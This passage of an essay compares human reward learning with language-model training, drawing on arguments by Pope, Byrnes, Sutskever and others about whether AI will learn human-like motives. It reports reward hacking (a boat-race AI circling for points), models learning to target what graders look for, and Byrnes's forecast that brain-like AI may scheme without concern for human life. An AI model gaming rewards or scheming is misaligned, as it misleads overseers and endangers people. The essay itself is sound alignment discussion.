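The rats that suddenly wanted salt are a harder case, because they approached the lever even though it had never brought them anything they liked. Pope accepts this, and told Filan that genes can build circuits that use an animal's learned predictions to change what it pursues. When Filan asked how genes could affect how often a person prays, Pope suggested that they might set how rewarding awe feels. The first step is therefore believable only if "reward signals" includes much more than a fixed reward for sugar or a smile. Even then, the step fits the desire for money better than sexual attraction, whose goal seems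 to be at least partly in place before birth.

### Rewards for people and rewards for AI

The second step is literally true. Amodei describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Some rewards depend on objective criteria, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right, and others on people's judgement. Developers began with tasks such as mathematics competitions, then added programming and many other kinds of work. Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice tasks, for example to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet.

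The rewards in AI training are very different from a person's. Training can reward a model directly for getting an algebra problem right. A child's brain has no innate reward for correct algebra, so a child who works hard at it does so for some other reason, such as curiosity or a parent's approval.

Chen and Macosko think this difference matters for safety. They describe the steering subsystem as a reward function with many parts, unlike that of the chess program AlphaZero, which gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. People have competing drives, so someone who is hungry may still avoid food that would mean pain or embarrassment. In their view, language models resemble a learning subsystem that has grown without a steering subsystem to match. Developers usually add alignment afterwards, by training a second model to predict which outputs people prefer and using its predictions as rewards.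 Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align because it lacks the elaborate set of opposing drives that evolution built. Adam Marblestone writes in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored what signals to train with.

More drives would not necessarily make an AI safer, though Chen and Macosko are right that the rewards differ. The mouse hypothalamus produces attacks on pups as well as care for them. Human drives also misfire when the world changes, as Chen and Macosko acknowledge. People eat too much refined sugar, much as an AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to score more by going in circles and collecting power-ups. It is also hard to say how many drives a language model lacks. A model that predicts people's preferences may take account of honesty, tact and usefulness, because the people who judged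 the outputs cared about all three.

Humans also get rewards from the start, because the steering subsystem is active from birth, while most language models get their first rewards after pre-training. Pope pointed to an exception, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, in which researchers labelled text as good or bad during pre-training so that they could later ask the model for good text. He thought this made training more like a human lifetime.

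In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described another difference to Patel. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem and then receive a single score that applies to all of them. The brain seems to update its estimates from moment to moment, as in the rule for learned wants. Sutskever suspects that emotions built in by evolution help provide these estimates. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage and then needed hours to choose his socks. One remembered case is weak evidence, but it suggests that innate signals might affect whether people can decide at all, as well as what they decide.

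### Learning from human text

Pre-training is the biggest problem for the third step. Sutskever told Patel that he didn't think it had a human equivalent. It has some similarities to both childhood and evolution and is meant to do what both do. But he said a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on, and understands what they know much more deeply.

| | Natural selection | A human lifetime | Training a language model |
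|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Connections in the network |
| Starting point | The previous generation's genes | Innate drives and large-scale wiring | Random numbers |
| What guides the change | Number of surviving descendants | Errors in predicting the senses, and many innate rewards | Errors in predicting text, then rewards for tasks and for outputs people prefer |

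Pope sees a closer match than Sutskever does. The brain constantly predicts what it will see, hear and feel, and he believes most human thinking ability comes from this prediction, with a smaller amount of reward learning to direct it. A language model similarly gets most of its ability from predicting text, with some reinforcement learning on top.

Byrnes objects that prediction determines behavior in a language model but not in a person. A child who has often heard her father swear at other drivers can predict that he will do it again, but she won't swear herself unless she also wants to. When a language model predicts the next word, that word is its output, so learning to predict what people write is the same as learning to write it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing in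 biology resembles it, including the way people imitate one another.

If he is right, a language model can learn to behave as if it had human motives without any of the rewards that produced them in people. The people who wrote its training text had a hypothalamus, and their drives influenced what they wrote. Neither comparison accounts for this. The nearest human case may be the children who copied a generous adult without being rewarded, but they may have had an innate drive to imitate.

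By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read a great deal during pre-training about honesty, kindness and what people expect of AI. A toddler, by contrast, starts receiving rewards while its concepts are still forming. The model therefore already has the concepts its developers would like it to value, whereas early humans had no concept of the genetic fitness that evolution selected for. The model may also have a good idea of what its graders look for, and could learn to aim at that instead.

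The lifetime comparison fits reinforcement learning better than pre-training, and reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training. In late 2025 Sutskever said that companies seemed to be using more computing power for it than for pre-training, though he based this on what people said on Twitter.

AI researchers try many designs and keep the ones that perform best, so their work might still resemble evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes agrees that developers may run automated searches for the best settings. He doesn't think this makes the comparison a good one, because people would still design most of the learning algorithm and understand how it works, whereas the brain's learning algorithm evolved without anyone understanding it.

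So the fourth step follows only in part. A human lifetime is a better analogy than evolution for how rewards shape a system's motivations, but a poor guide to what a language model has already absorbed from human writing.

### Why Byrnes still expects danger

Byrnes accepts the lifetime comparison, at least for future AI that learns as the brain does, but he is still very pessimistic. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that without a conceptual breakthrough, such an AI will scheme and pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

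His reason is that people get their reward function from their genes, while developers have to write one for an AI. He imagines a slot in the program where they can put any reward function. Nobody knows what to put there to make an AI care about people, and he thinks most of the obvious candidates would produce one that doesn't. A good upbringing wouldn't solve this, because it works on children who already have innate social drives.

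Byrnes argues that concern for others can't come from learning alone. His example is MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He also cites the cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and the desire for company, and expects people to have similar ones.

The MuZero example shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that it needs a reward for kindness. An AI rewarded for working well with people might learn to be kind because kindness led to reward. Byrnes would worry about how it would act once kindness no longer did. People have no innate reward for money, yet some go on caring about it long after they have enough, so a learned want can outlast its original purpose. But it can also fade, as the update rule predicts, and because no one has isolated an innate drive for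 compassion in people, we don't know whether human kindness is innate or learned.

Byrnes also thinks developers can't easily reward good solutions without rewarding loopholes. Developers want an AI to find clever methods they would never have thought of, and going in circles to win points is one such method.

Present-day language models don't behave as Byrnes fears AI will. In the introduction to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the interviewer is surprised that Anthropic's programming assistant had become so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes credits this mostly to imitation of human text, and doesn't expect it to carry over to AI that gets its abilities mainly from reward. His forecast therefore depends on a different kind of AI replacing language models, which he guesses will happen in 5 to 25 years. Marblestone notes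 that if language models are sufficient, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. But if the use of reinforcement learning keeps growing, language models could come to resemble the systems Byrnes worries about without any change of design.

### More control than parents have

The optimists reply that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Parents can't choose a child's innate rewards and have trouble competing with them. They can't see or adjust the connections in the child's brain, and they control only some of what the child experiences. Developers choose the training data, decide what to reward and can score every output. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, says developers play the role of the innate reward system in this comparison.

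Developers also have a better method than parents for changing behaviour. For each connection in a network, an algorithm can calculate which small change would improve the output, and training then makes that change. Pope argues that this gives much better control than trying to influence a system from the outside, even if the developer doesn't understand how the network works. Parents can't adjust a child's brain this way, so they have to guess whether a scolding taught the child to be honest or only to hide things better.

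Evolution had even less control than parents. In the 2023 post, Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one small adjustment per generation. To fail the way evolution did, he says, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human values, let it do billions of times more learning than they did themselves, and never step in. He thinks no sensible developer would do this.

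This answers the evolution comparison well but answers Byrnes only partly. Being able to set any reward helps only if developers know which rewards lead to which wants. Parents can manage with crude methods because genes have already set most of the rewards that shape a child's wants. Byrnes adds that a brain-like AI would keep learning after its release. Developers would have to keep pausing it to check how its wants had changed, and a less careful competitor could get ahead by skipping those checks.

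Developers also don't use all the control they have. Sutskever said that pre-training is attractive partly because nobody has to think hard about which data to include, and that it is very difficult to work out how a model relies on that data. In reinforcement learning, developers do have to choose the training tasks, and he thinks they sometimes choose ones that will help a new model do well on published tests. Such training rewards a model for what makes it look good at launch, which may not be what its developers or anyone else most wanted it to learn.
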